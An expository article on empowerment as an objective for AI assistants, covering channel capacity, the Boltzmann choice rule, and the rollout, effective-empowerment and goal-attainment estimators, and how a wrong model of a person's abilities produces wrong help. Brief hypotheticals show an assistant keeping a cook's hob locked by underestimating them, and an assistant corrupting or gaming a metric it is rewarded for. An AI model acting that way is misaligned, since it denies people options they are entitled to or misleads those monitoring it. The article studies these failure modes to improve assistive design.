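# Estimating a person's empowerment with a wrong model of what they can do

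## What empowerment measures and where assumptions about the person enter

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much someone's own actions can change what happens next. Researchers proposed it in 2005 for animals and simulated creatures, and have since made it an objective for AI assistants, rewarding a robot or a coding tool for increasing what the person it works with can bring about. This approach is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to work out what the person wants. It still has to estimate which actions the person can perform, how reliably they can perform them, how far ahead they plan, and which of their options they notice. These estimates, right or wrong, make up the assistant's capability model of the person. Every empowerment estimate depends on such a model, though the model is often left unstated.

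Assistants more usually guess a person's goal from their behaviour and then help with that goal. The guess can fail, for example when the true goal is not among the candidates. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with maximising the person's empowerment, using a small grid world where four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and an assistant could move the blocks. A goal-guessing assistant with two candidate goals got the person to the goal every time if the true goal was one of the two, and 55% of the time if it was not. An assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time without any candidates, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for goal-guessing when the true goal was a candidate. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that help people write code,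 and participants in its 18-person study preferred the resulting assistant to a baseline 78% of the time. These results are rates of success and preference, not measurements of empowerment in bits. In the grid world, the assistant correctly assumed that the person could step into any free neighbouring square.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. If a person may end up in any of four rooms, all equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, which is how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which room. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one thing falls when an observer learns another. Write $A$ for what the person does and $S$ for the state of the world afterwards:

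$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome for an observer who does not know what the person did, and $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows. The difference is zero if the outcome never varies, or if it varies a lot but for reasons that have nothing to do with the person.

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output, perhaps with errors. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between the input and the output that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. Because capacity doesn't depend on which inputs are actually sent, a telephone line has the same capacity whether or not anyone is speaking.

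Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treated acting in the world as sending a message through such a channel. The sequence of actions goes in, the world does whatever it does, and some later state comes out. For a starting state $s$ and a sequence of $T$ actions, empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_T)} I(A_1,\dots,A_T;\, S_T \mid s)$$

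The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. In the original definition, $S_T$ was the reading of the agent's own sensor. Du and colleagues, like most researchers who work on assistance, use the state of the world instead.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes the maximising distribution as a device for scoring the state, not a model of what the human will do, though the maximum is easy to misread as a prediction. Klyubin and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence. The formula therefore leaves out the person's habits and wishes but includes their abilities, through the probabilities that link actions to outcomes.

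### Four doors

Suppose a person is in a hall with four doors, each of which reliably opens onto a different room, and $T$ is one step. Each choice has one certain result, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero, and the maximum comes from making the outcome as varied as possible. Choosing each door a quarter of the time achieves this and gives 2 bits. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) state that when each action has exactly one outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach.

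If two of the doors instead lead to the same room, only three outcomes remain, so empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. A person who picked evenly among the four doors would generate only 1.5 bits, because they would land in the shared room half the time. To reach the maximum, they would have to enter each room a third of the time, but they could split the shared room's third between its two doors in any way.

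Du and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot operates four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and door D leads to the same place as door C. Opening all four therefore gives the person no more empowerment than opening B and C, because either way they can reach two places, which is 1 bit. The floor plan shows that C and D lead to the same place, but ruling out A also requires knowing the person's size, so a robot that used only the floor plan would count three places.

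The hall example also shows how empowerment differs from two related measures. Someone who walks through the same door every day still has 2 bits of empowerment in front of four good doors. Their effective empowerment, the information that their actual behaviour carries about later states, is zero. Goal-attainment power is how likely the person is to reach each of many goals they might have, given how they really act. These measures can differ widely. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four possible goals, three time steps and an assistant that must choose what the person controls. A board of seven switches that matter to none of the goals scores 9 bits of empowerment (counting the whole path of states, not just the last), while an arrangement that lets the person reach any of the four goals scores 3.70 bits. Even a perfectly accurate capability model would not fix this, because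 the person really can flip the switches.

### Where the formula presupposes a person

Anyone estimating a person's empowerment has to specify which actions the person can take, how reliable each action is, the time horizon, the person's ability to react along the way, and what the person knows.

The choice of action set can reverse which places have higher empowerment. Salge and colleagues show this with a simulated agent in a grid world that contains one box. If the agent can push the box and perceive its position, the agent's five-step empowerment rises near the box, because it can change the box's position as well as its own. If it cannot push the box, the box is just an obstacle, and empowerment drops near it. An assistant that tried to increase a person's empowerment but wrongly assumed they could push the box would lead them toward it, where their empowerment is lower.

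Reliability enters through $p(S_T \mid a_1,\dots,a_T)$, the probability of each outcome given each action sequence. In the earlier example of four doors and four rooms, if the person gets through the door they aim for seven times in ten and through each of the others one time in ten, empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.64. It would fall to the same value if the person were perfectly reliable but faulty doors produced the same probabilities, because the formula doesn't separate the person's errors from the doors' faults. Small errors also add up over a sequence. Someone who gets each step right nine times in ten, with independent errors, completes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

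The designer picks the horizon $T$, the number of steps the estimator lets the person's actions run. In a maze of 100 squares with five possible moves, Salge and colleagues find that one-step empowerment reflects only the walls right next to the agent, so a tiny cell can score the same as an open field. At five steps, scores range from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable squares). At 100 steps, the agent can get from any square to any other, so every square scores the same. For a person, a long horizon also assumes that they can keep a plan that long in mind and carry it out. Five moves over ten steps already make almost ten million sequences, and the maximum treats them all as available.

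The original formula also fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Engineers call this open-loop control; closed-loop control lets each action depend on what has happened so far. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a grid world where the difference is drastic. Its squares alternate in colour like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move drops the agent into a trap that it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail to move the agent, so if it commits to a sequence, it soon loses track of which colour it is on. Its open-loop empowerment is therefore low in this area and falls further as the sequences get longer, while an agent that looks before each step can cross safely. Salge and colleagues had guessed three years earlier that feedback would change little in most settings. One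 purpose-built example does not refute that, but applying the guess to people is risky because they do nearly everything with feedback.

Measures that let the person react can instead overestimate their empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, which is never lower than the open-loop one because the strategies it maximises over include fixed action sequences. Those strategies also include ones that respond correctly to every state at every step, which a person who reacts half a second late cannot carry out.

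The remaining assumption concerns the person's knowledge, which affects both ends of the channel. Suppose two unmarked switches are connected to two lamps, wired either straight or crossed with equal probability. Someone who knows the wiring can light whichever lamp they choose, so they have 1 bit of empowerment. Someone who doesn't know it has zero, because as far as they can tell, each switch lights each lamp half the time. Salge and colleagues show more generally that average empowerment with full knowledge of the state is at least as large as with partial knowledge, which is at least as large as with none. Conditioning on the true state, as the formula above does, therefore implicitly assumes that the person knows the wiring. Gregor and colleagues make a related point about skill, that an option adds no empowerment if the agent cannot learn to use it.

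The other end of the channel is what the person perceives of the result. A neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but you will never know you have that control if you never perceive the effect, directly or indirectly. Klyubin and colleagues therefore ended the channel at the agent's own sensor. The assistance version replaces the sensor with the state of the world, which amounts to assuming that the person can tell apart every outcome that the assistant can.

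The grid-world results are calculations about simulated agents whose abilities the researchers set. They show that the estimate is sensitive to each assumption, but not which values fit people.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

How well a person chooses among the things they can do is not on that list, because the maximum stands in for their choosing. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object to exactly this: an assistant that maximises channel capacity would present people with as many options as possible, however badly they cope with long menus. Effective empowerment and goal-attainment power put the person's behaviour back in, and for that an assistant needs a model of imperfect choice. The commonest one is the Boltzmann rule. It makes the probability of picking option $a$ proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{value})$:

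$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta V(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta V(b))}$$

$V(a)$ is how good option $a$ is by the person's own standards. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity they always choose the best. With two options one unit of value apart, a person with $\beta = 1$ picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 3$ picks it 95% of the time. $\beta$ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of $V$, since doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

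The rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in 1959 proposed that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is on offer. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows that if those odds depend only on the difference in value, and better options always get higher probability, then the exponential form is the only one possible for three or more options. (Others derive the same rule from the cost of processing information.)

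Pitis also notes that Luce's condition breaks down when options are similar or overlap. If a person is offered three equally attractive doors, two of which lead to the same room, the Boltzmann rule predicts that they will enter that room two times in three. Adding another equally attractive door to that room raises the share to three in four. Empowerment counts all the doors to the same room as one option. An assistant that combines the Boltzmann rule with empowerment must therefore first decide what counts as an option.

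A longer menu also makes a person less likely to pick the best option. Suppose one option is worth one unit more than each of the others and $\beta$ is 3. The person picks it 87% of the time among four options, 51% among twenty and 17% among a hundred. Whether real people's choices worsen at that rate is an empirical question, and a single $\beta$ describes them only crudely. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that practitioners usually hold $\beta$ constant, which treats every mistake as uniform noise, whereas people's errors are often systematic and depend on the situation.

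### Overestimation and underestimation

Overestimation means assuming that a person can do more, act more steadily, plan further ahead or notice more than they really can. Suppose a household robot spends the morning clearing boxes off the stairs so that the resident can get to the upper floor, but the resident cannot climb stairs. The robot estimates that the resident's options have grown, when in fact they have not changed and the path to the garden is still blocked.

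Underestimation means assuming that a person is less able than they are. For example, a kitchen assistant keeps the gas hob locked because the cook's hands shake and it models the cook as unable to set the flame precisely. In fact, the cook has managed for years by bracing one wrist against the counter. Under the assistant's model, the cook cannot use the hob reliably, so locking it does not lower their estimated empowerment. An assistant that relied only on this estimate would have no reason to unlock the hob.

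If the robot in Du and colleagues' door example can open only two of the four doors, both errors can be measured in bits. A robot that wrongly thinks the person fits through door A values opening A and B at 1 bit, the same as opening B and C. If it opens A and B, the person can reach only one place and has zero bits of empowerment. A robot that wrongly thinks the person cannot get through B calculates no loss from shutting it, when shutting it actually removes 1 bit.

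An estimator can overestimate some of a person's abilities and underestimate others. An open-loop calculation with a horizon of twenty steps assumes that the person can plan all twenty steps in advance, which few people could manage, and that they can't adjust their actions to what they see along the way. The two errors may cancel in the total number of bits, but the assistant will still be wrong about which doors to open.

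## How current estimators represent the person

Computing channel capacity exactly requires the probability of every outcome after every possible action sequence. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, becomes unworkable when there are many states or the sequences are long, so researchers who want an assistant to run in real time estimate something simpler. Some simulate random actions and measure how widely the outcomes spread. Others learn from what the person has done, or estimate how likely the person is to reach each of many goals. Each method uses a simplified model of the person, and the assistant's estimate of the person's options can only be as accurate as that model.

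### Random rollouts

To score a state, Du and colleagues simulate runs of random actions from it and compare where the runs end. When the states are discrete, they count the different end states and take the logarithm. In a continuous world, almost every run ends somewhere new, so they use the variance of the end states instead. They multiply the score by a constant and add it to any other reward the assistant has, such as a penalty for collisions. They tested the variance version, with ten runs per state, on 20 people in a lunar-landing video game.

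The simulated person picks actions at random from a list, without observing the results. The random runs are meant to explore what is within reach, not to model how people act. They explore badly when getting somewhere takes a particular sequence of moves. Suppose a room is ten steps away by a single route, with five possible moves at each step. A random run finds the room about once in ten million tries, whereas a person who wants to go there walks there. Over long horizons, the method therefore underestimates the empowerment of purposeful people. It also overestimates the empowerment of anyone who can't perform some of the listed actions, because the simulation draws from the whole list.

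Variance brings a further assumption about skill. The spread of end states has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid A)\big]$$

The first part comes from differences between actions, and the second from noise that remains once the action is fixed. Only the first reflects the person's influence. Du and colleagues state that their score assumes the noise is equal in every state and weak compared with the effects of the actions. Under those assumptions, the second part is a small constant and doesn't change which state scores higher. But people's precision varies. A hand that is steady when the elbow rests on a table may shake when the arm is outstretched. If the simulation includes that shaking, the end states spread out more when the arm is outstretched, and the score rises even though the person has less control.

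Variance also depends on how far apart the outcomes are, which empowerment ignores. Suppose someone can end up at either end of a 20-metre corridor but nowhere in between. Their empowerment is 1 bit, and if half the runs finish at each end, the variance is 100 square metres. If they can instead stop at any of 21 marks a metre apart, their empowerment is 4.4 bits, but the variance is about 37 square metres if the runs are spread evenly over the marks. An assistant that maximised variance would choose the corridor with two options.

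In the grid world with heavy blocks, Du and colleagues could use the counting version, with 1,000 simulated runs per estimate. A program that headed straight for its goal stood in for the person. Either two blocks trapped it in a corner or four trapped it in the centre. Each method had 100 trials with random goals. A trial failed if the program hadn't reached its goal within 1,000 steps, and the step counts leave out failed trials.

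| Assistant | Corner: success, mean steps | Centre: success, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 | 100%, 1.91 |
| Guesses between two goals, true goal included | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, true goal missing | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Guesses among all squares | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Counts end states | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
| Uses variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

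The goal-guessing assistants failed by putting a block on the true goal. The simulated person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing changed. Counting end states avoids this problem because moving the block off the goal gives the person one more square to stand on. The variance score is cruder and occasionally led the assistant to block the goal too.

The assistant's capability model was correct throughout the experiment, so the results don't show how any of these methods would perform with a person who could not make some of the moves.

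### Effective empowerment

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replace the imagined actions with real ones. They define effective empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the person's action at time $t$ and $s^+$ is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead that tends to be: about ten steps on average at 0.9, and about a hundred at 0.99. There is no maximum over action distributions in this formula. The person's own behaviour supplies the actions, and the assistant's behaviour affects what follows from them.

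Estimating this directly would require the probability of every future state, which is out of reach in a complex environment. Myers and colleagues instead train neural networks to tell likely futures from unlikely ones. One network takes the current state and both parties' actions, and learns to give a high score to a state that really did follow and low scores to states taken from other moments in the record. Another learns the same task without the person's action as an input. After training, the difference between their scores approximates

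$$\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a)}{P(s^+ \mid s)}$$

up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. (The assistant's action, which both networks receive, is left out here for readability.) Suppose that a finished onion soup has a 30% chance of being the later state, and a 60% chance once it is known that the cook has just picked up an onion. The ratio is 2, so this action and this future contribute 1 bit. Averaged over the cook's actual behaviour, these terms give the mutual information, and the assistant learns by trial and error to make it large.

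This method doesn't need a list of the person's abilities, which removes one source of overestimation, since actions they never perform can't raise the estimate. But it also ignores abilities they hold in reserve. If a resident never uses the fire escape, blocking it doesn't lower the estimate. Random behaviour counts in full. Someone who goes through one of four doors at random, each leading to a different room, generates 2 bits of effective empowerment even if they can't get to the room they want. If a tremor makes a person hit the wrong button, the record contains the button they hit, and the networks can't distinguish the slip from a choice.

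The evidence that the method helps comes from simulations. In harder versions of the grid world, with five to ten blocks, the method of Du and colleagues earned less than an assistant that acted at random, while the assistant trained on effective empowerment did much better. With two blocks, the two methods ended up about equal, and effective empowerment took longer to learn. Myers and colleagues then tested their method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for finished dishes.

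| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the cook's reward | Random rollouts | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the cramped room, random rollouts produced an assistant that did far worse than one that moved at random. One plausible reason is that a cook who acts at random almost never finishes a dish, so the spread of end states mostly reflects where the cook can walk. Effective empowerment instead uses the actions of a cook who is actually cooking. In the coordination ring, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. It did this because following the cook made the cook's choice of pot matter more.

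The cook, however, was a neural network trained to imitate human play (behaviour cloning). It doesn't tire, change its habits or learn what the assistant is good for. The assistant could practise with it for as long as training required, which a real person would be unlikely to tolerate. Myers and colleagues ran no tests with real people and acknowledge that people may behave differently. The method also requires observing the person's actions and assumes that the person and the assistant see the same state. The scores are game points, so they are evidence of better teamwork and only indirectly of greater human influence.

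There is also a theorem that connects effective empowerment to what the person wants. Let $J$ be the person's average reward across many possible reward functions. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

so raising effective empowerment raises a guaranteed minimum for the person's average reward. The person must choose by the Boltzmann rule with rationality parameter $\beta$. Their possible reward functions must spread evenly over all ways of dividing value among the states, so that no state is more likely to matter than any other. Every state must be reachable, and the horizon must be very long (the theorem gives no figure for how long).

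These conditions affect how much the guarantee is worth. For the same effective empowerment, doubling $\beta$ halves the guaranteed reward, because a precise chooser's actions carry a lot of information even when little is at stake. The even spread of rewards is a strange assumption about people, who mostly care whether dinner is ready, not which floor tile the cook is standing on. Myers and colleagues note that other spreads would need a correction term. The proof also relies on a long horizon, over which the effect of any single action disappears. The action is then informative about the distant state only because both depend on the person's goal. In that limit, effective empowerment measures how much an action reveals about the goal, which is quite different from the everyday idea of influence. The Overcooked cook only ever tries to make dishes and so doesn't meet the condition on rewards,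 which means the game results and the theorem support the method separately.

### Goal-attainment power

Goal-attainment power starts from a list of goals that the person might have. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the garden. Heitzig and Potham define the person's capability for a goal $g$ step by step:

$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if the interaction ends in } s \text{ and } s \text{ is not in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

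Here $s'$ is the next state, given how this person acts when they want $g$, how other people act and how the assistant acts. The discount $\gamma_h$, just below 1, makes slow success count for a little less than quick success. Suppose the garden is three steps away, the person gets each step right nine times in ten, and any mistake ends the attempt. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, their capability is $(0.99 \times 0.9)^3$, or about 0.71. The person's power in a state then adds up all the goals:

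$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. For example, adding an unreachable goal should change nothing, and power in two unrelated situations should add up. The exponent $\zeta$ must be above 1 because they also prefer reliability, meaning that power should rise if one goal becomes less likely and an already likelier one gains the same amount of probability. Someone could reasonably object that two even chances are worth as much as a good chance and a poor one. They suggest setting $\zeta$ to 2 for symmetry. With $k$ separate goals, a person in full control has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. They find it natural that someone whose outcome is purely random should have $-\log_2 k$ bits, which is true only if $\zeta$ is 2.

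In the hall with four good doors, if we count the four rooms as the goals and ignore the discount, $W$ is 2 bits for a person who always reaches the room they want, the same as their ordinary empowerment. If they succeed seven times in ten, $W$ is $\log_2(4 \times 0.49)$, or 0.97 bits. If they land in a random room whatever they want, $W$ is −2 bits. The person who blundered through the doors and scored 2 bits of effective empowerment therefore gets the lowest possible score on this measure.

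None of this determines how the person behaves. The formula takes as given a model of what the person would do for each goal, including goals they may never have had. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, fill the gap with a mixture of habit and imperfect choice:

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \nu\, \pi^0(a \mid s, g) + (1-\nu)\, \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,g,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(s,g,b))}$$

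With probability $\nu$ the person follows a habit $\pi^0$, and otherwise they choose by the Boltzmann rule, where $Q$ is how good they think action $a$ is for reaching $g$. In the four-door example, with $\beta = 3$ and a value of 1 for the right door and 0 for the others, a person with no habits picks the right door 87% of the time, and with $\zeta = 2$ their power is 1.60 bits. If they walk through the first door out of habit three times in ten, whatever they want, their chance of reaching the first room when they want to rises to 91%, their chance for each of the others falls to 61%, and their power drops to 0.96 bits.

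The model also includes the person's beliefs about what other people will do, which can reflect social norms. The person is pessimistic about the assistant and expects it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out in advance. Suppose the assistant will fetch either tea or coffee, depending on which of two unlabelled buttons the person presses. In the model, both buttons look equally bad to the person, who presses one at random and gets the right drink half the time, which gives −1 bit. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits itself to the labels, a person who always picks the better option has 1 bit. Labelling therefore raises the measure, which the assistant maximises, by 2 bits. Because the model treats people's choices as imperfect, the assistant also limits the length of menus and sometimes asks for confirmation.

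Heitzig and Potham say they chose the pessimistic belief for the incentive it gives the assistant, not for realism. This is a defensible design, but it makes the estimate deliberately wrong. A person who correctly guesses what an unlabelled button does has more power than the assistant calculates. The parameters can also make the estimate too high. Heitzig and Potham warn that an assistant might end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of people, and engage in "wishful thinking" about how well they choose. They also allow $\beta$ to vary with the situation, which rewards the assistant for leading people into situations where they choose well. An assistant that misjudges which situations those are will lead people into the wrong ones.

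Their one experiment used a small grid world in which a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid. Every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the assistant learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The experiment checks the assistant's behaviour with a simulated person whose decision rule the assistant had already learned, so it doesn't test whether the mixture of habit and Boltzmann choice describes real people. Their 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests with real people to future work.

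### Why classical empowerment fits a perfect chooser

We can use the goal-based measure to say exactly what sort of person ordinary empowerment assumes. Heitzig and Potham consider a single decision, make each outcome its own goal, set $\zeta$ to 1, and assume the person always takes the action most likely to achieve their goal. $W$ is then at least as large as empowerment. If every action has one certain result, the two are equal, because both count the outcomes the person can reach.

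When the person chooses less well, $W$ falls but empowerment doesn't change. In the hall with four good doors, $W$ at $\zeta = 1$ is 1.80 bits for a Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 3$ and zero for somebody who chooses at random, while empowerment is 2 bits for both.

An assistant that uses classical empowerment can represent a person's mistakes in carrying out a choice, but not their confusion about the options. Mistakes in carrying out a choice lower empowerment, as when a person aims for the second door and stumbles through the third. But if they aim for the third door because they misread the sign, no adjustment of the probabilities that link actions to outcomes properly describes the mistake.

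### What connects information and goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved how the two kinds of measure are related. Their link is goal revelation: the number of bits that an observer who watches what happens would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. For any state,

$$B \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{realised influence} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

Realised influence is the information that the person's actual actions carry about the whole path of states, so it is closely related to effective empowerment. $B$ is calculated from goal-attainment power and rises with it. The chain holds because if people usually get what they want, an observer can guess their goal from what happened, so the path must contain at least $B$ of information about the goal. The goal can affect the path only through the person's actions, so the actions must carry at least as much information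 about the path. No behaviour can carry more than the channel's capacity. The lower bound requires that no path satisfies two goals at once and that all goals are equally likely beforehand.

None of these guarantees works in reverse. The board of seven useless switches scores high on empowerment, but the person can't attain any of their goals with it. High goal revelation doesn't ensure success either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals, where the person gets what they want 90% of the time and goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wiring is swapped so that each choice produces the other result, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. An assistant that maximised only goal revelation would have no reason to prefer the working interface. The example assumes the person's behaviour stays fixed. Most people would soon notice a simple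 swap and press the other button, but someone who couldn't work out the new wiring would keep failing.

The theory also expresses realised influence as the sum of goal revelation and the variation in the person's actions that their goal doesn't explain. This unexplained variation includes exploration, absent-mindedness and slips of the hand, so a measure of realised influence can reward an assistant for amplifying a person's errors.

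How much these differences matter in ordinary cases is less clear. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random one-step environments with 50 states each, in which the person always chose the best action. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the lower bound $B$ 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 57.8% of the time, and goal revelation and $B$ did so 41.8% of the time. With 50 states to choose from, chance agreement would be only 2%, not the 50% implied by their comparison of the first figure to a coin flip, so the measures have a lot in common. However, every outcome in these environments was a possible goal and no wiring was crossed, which favours agreement.

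As with the other results, the lower bound applies to the person in the model. If the assistant overestimates how well someone pursues their goals, $B$ is a guarantee about a more capable person who doesn't exist. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second bound that avoids this problem by using records of real interactions. It needs the share of occasions on which the person attained the goal they were pursuing, $\bar P$, and the share of goals that a typical path satisfies anyway, $q$:

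$$\text{goal revelation} \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}$$

If there are ten possible goals, a typical path satisfies 1.5 of them, and the person succeeds 80% of the time, the bound is about 1.5 bits out of a possible 3.3. Calculating it requires no assumption about planning or precision, but someone has to record the person's goal on each attempt. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound only for monitoring, since an assistant rewarded for it could corrupt it.

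The three families of estimators make these assumptions about the person:

| Family | Skill | Horizon | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rollouts | Can perform every listed action; noise is equally strong everywhere | A fixed number of steps, set by the designer | None: the simulated actions ignore what happens along the way |
| Effective empowerment | Has only the abilities that show in recorded behaviour; slips count as choices | A random number of steps, with distant states less likely | Whatever the behaviour reflects; person and assistant see the same state |
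| Goal-attainment power | Pursues each goal as a given model predicts; in the 2025 version, through habit and Boltzmann choice | Until the goal or the end of the interaction, with a discount for delay | Part of the given model; in the 2025 version, the person knows the assistant's commitments and otherwise expects the worst |

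## How a wrong skill assumption becomes wrong help

A mistaken capability model affects the person only through what the assistant does. The assistant uses the model to score its possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. The loss is how much less empowerment this action gives the person than the best action would, given their true abilities. Even a badly wrong model causes no loss if it still leads the assistant to choose the best action.

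### Eight fiddly controls or two easy ones

Suppose an assistant is setting up a control panel with room for either eight small controls or two large ones, each with a different effect. The person never misses a large control. When they aim for a small one, they hit a wrong control with probability ε, and each of the other seven is equally likely to be the one they hit.

The two large controls give 1 bit of empowerment. With the eight small ones, the maximum comes from using all of them equally often, which makes the uncertainty about the outcome 3 bits. We then subtract the uncertainty that remains once we know which control the person aimed for. That consists of whether they slipped, which is worth $H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ bits, and, if they did, which of the seven they hit:

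$$C(\varepsilon) = 3 - H(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon \log_2 7$$

(Engineers rate brain–computer interfaces, which let people select targets on a screen through recordings of their brain activity, with the same formula divided by the time per selection. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* lists its assumptions, including equal use of all targets and evenly spread errors.)

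| Slip probability | Eight small controls | Two large controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.3 | 1.28 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.37 | 1.01 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 0.60 bits | 1 bit |

Eight controls give the person more empowerment than two until the slip probability rises just above 0.37. If the assistant assumes a slip probability of 0.1 and the truth is 0.5, it installs eight controls and expects 2.25 bits. The person gets 0.60 bits, when two controls would have given them 1. If the assistant assumes 0.5 and the truth is 0.1, it installs two controls, and the person gets 1 bit when they could have had 2.25. Underestimating the person's skill therefore loses 1.25 bits and overestimating it loses 0.40, but with other numbers overestimating could lose more.

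A wrong slip rate does no harm if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the true rate. An assistant that assumes 0.1 when the true rate is 0.3 overestimates the person's empowerment by almost a bit but still installs the right panel. One that assumes 0.35 when the true rate is 0.40 installs the wrong panel, but the person loses only 0.09 bits because the two panels are almost equally good at that rate. In general, the loss can't exceed the error in the estimated difference between the two options. Errors that shift every score equally cancel out. For example, if the assistant is only deciding whether to mount the eight controls on the left or the right, and the person slips equally often on both sides, it doesn't matter what slip rate the assistant assumes.

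This reasoning applies to an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring action. Heitzig and Potham's assistant instead chooses each action with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's score in bits and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the assistant favours the best one. They want some randomness because an action may score well only through an error in the model. But this randomness means that errors can matter even when the ranking is right. If we use the capacities above as scores and set $\beta_r$ to 4, an assistant that correctly assumes a slip rate of 0.1 installs the eight controls 97% of the time. If it wrongly assumes 0.3, it installs them only 68% of the time, and the person loses 0.36 bits on average.

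The assistant also needs to know where the slips land. Suppose the eight controls sit in a ring, and a person who misses always hits one of the two neighbours. The last term of the formula shrinks from $\varepsilon\log_2 7$ to $\varepsilon$, and at a slip rate of 0.5 the panel gives 1.5 bits instead of 0.60. With this pattern the eight controls beat the two at every slip rate, partly because some controls, such as the first and the fourth, can never produce the same result. At a slip rate of 0.5, an assistant that knew the rate but assumed evenly spread slips would install two controls, and the person would lose half a bit.

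The threshold of 0.37 also depends on using channel capacity as the measure. Suppose the person is equally likely to want any of the eight effects. With two large controls they can get what they want a quarter of the time, and with eight small ones they get it half the time even at a slip rate of 0.5. Their success rate is therefore higher with eight controls up to a slip rate of 0.75, and their goal-attainment power with ζ = 2 is higher with eight up to 0.5. For someone who slips 40% of the time, an assistant that maximises capacity would install two controls, and one that maximises goal-attainment power would install eight, even if both have the same correct capability model.

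### How many options to offer

The person at the control panel knows what they want and misses it. People also pick badly because there is too much to compare. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out how many options an assistant should offer to someone who chooses by the Boltzmann rule. Each option leads to a different outcome, and the person might want any of them. If the option they want has a value of 1 and the others 0, the probability that they pick it from a menu of $k$ is

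$$P = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1} = \frac{A+1}{A+k}, \qquad A = e^{\beta} - 1$$

Their goal-attainment power, leaving out the discount for delay, is then

$$W(k) = \log_2\!\left(k P^{\zeta}\right) = \log_2 k + \zeta\log_2(A+1) - \zeta\log_2(A+k)$$

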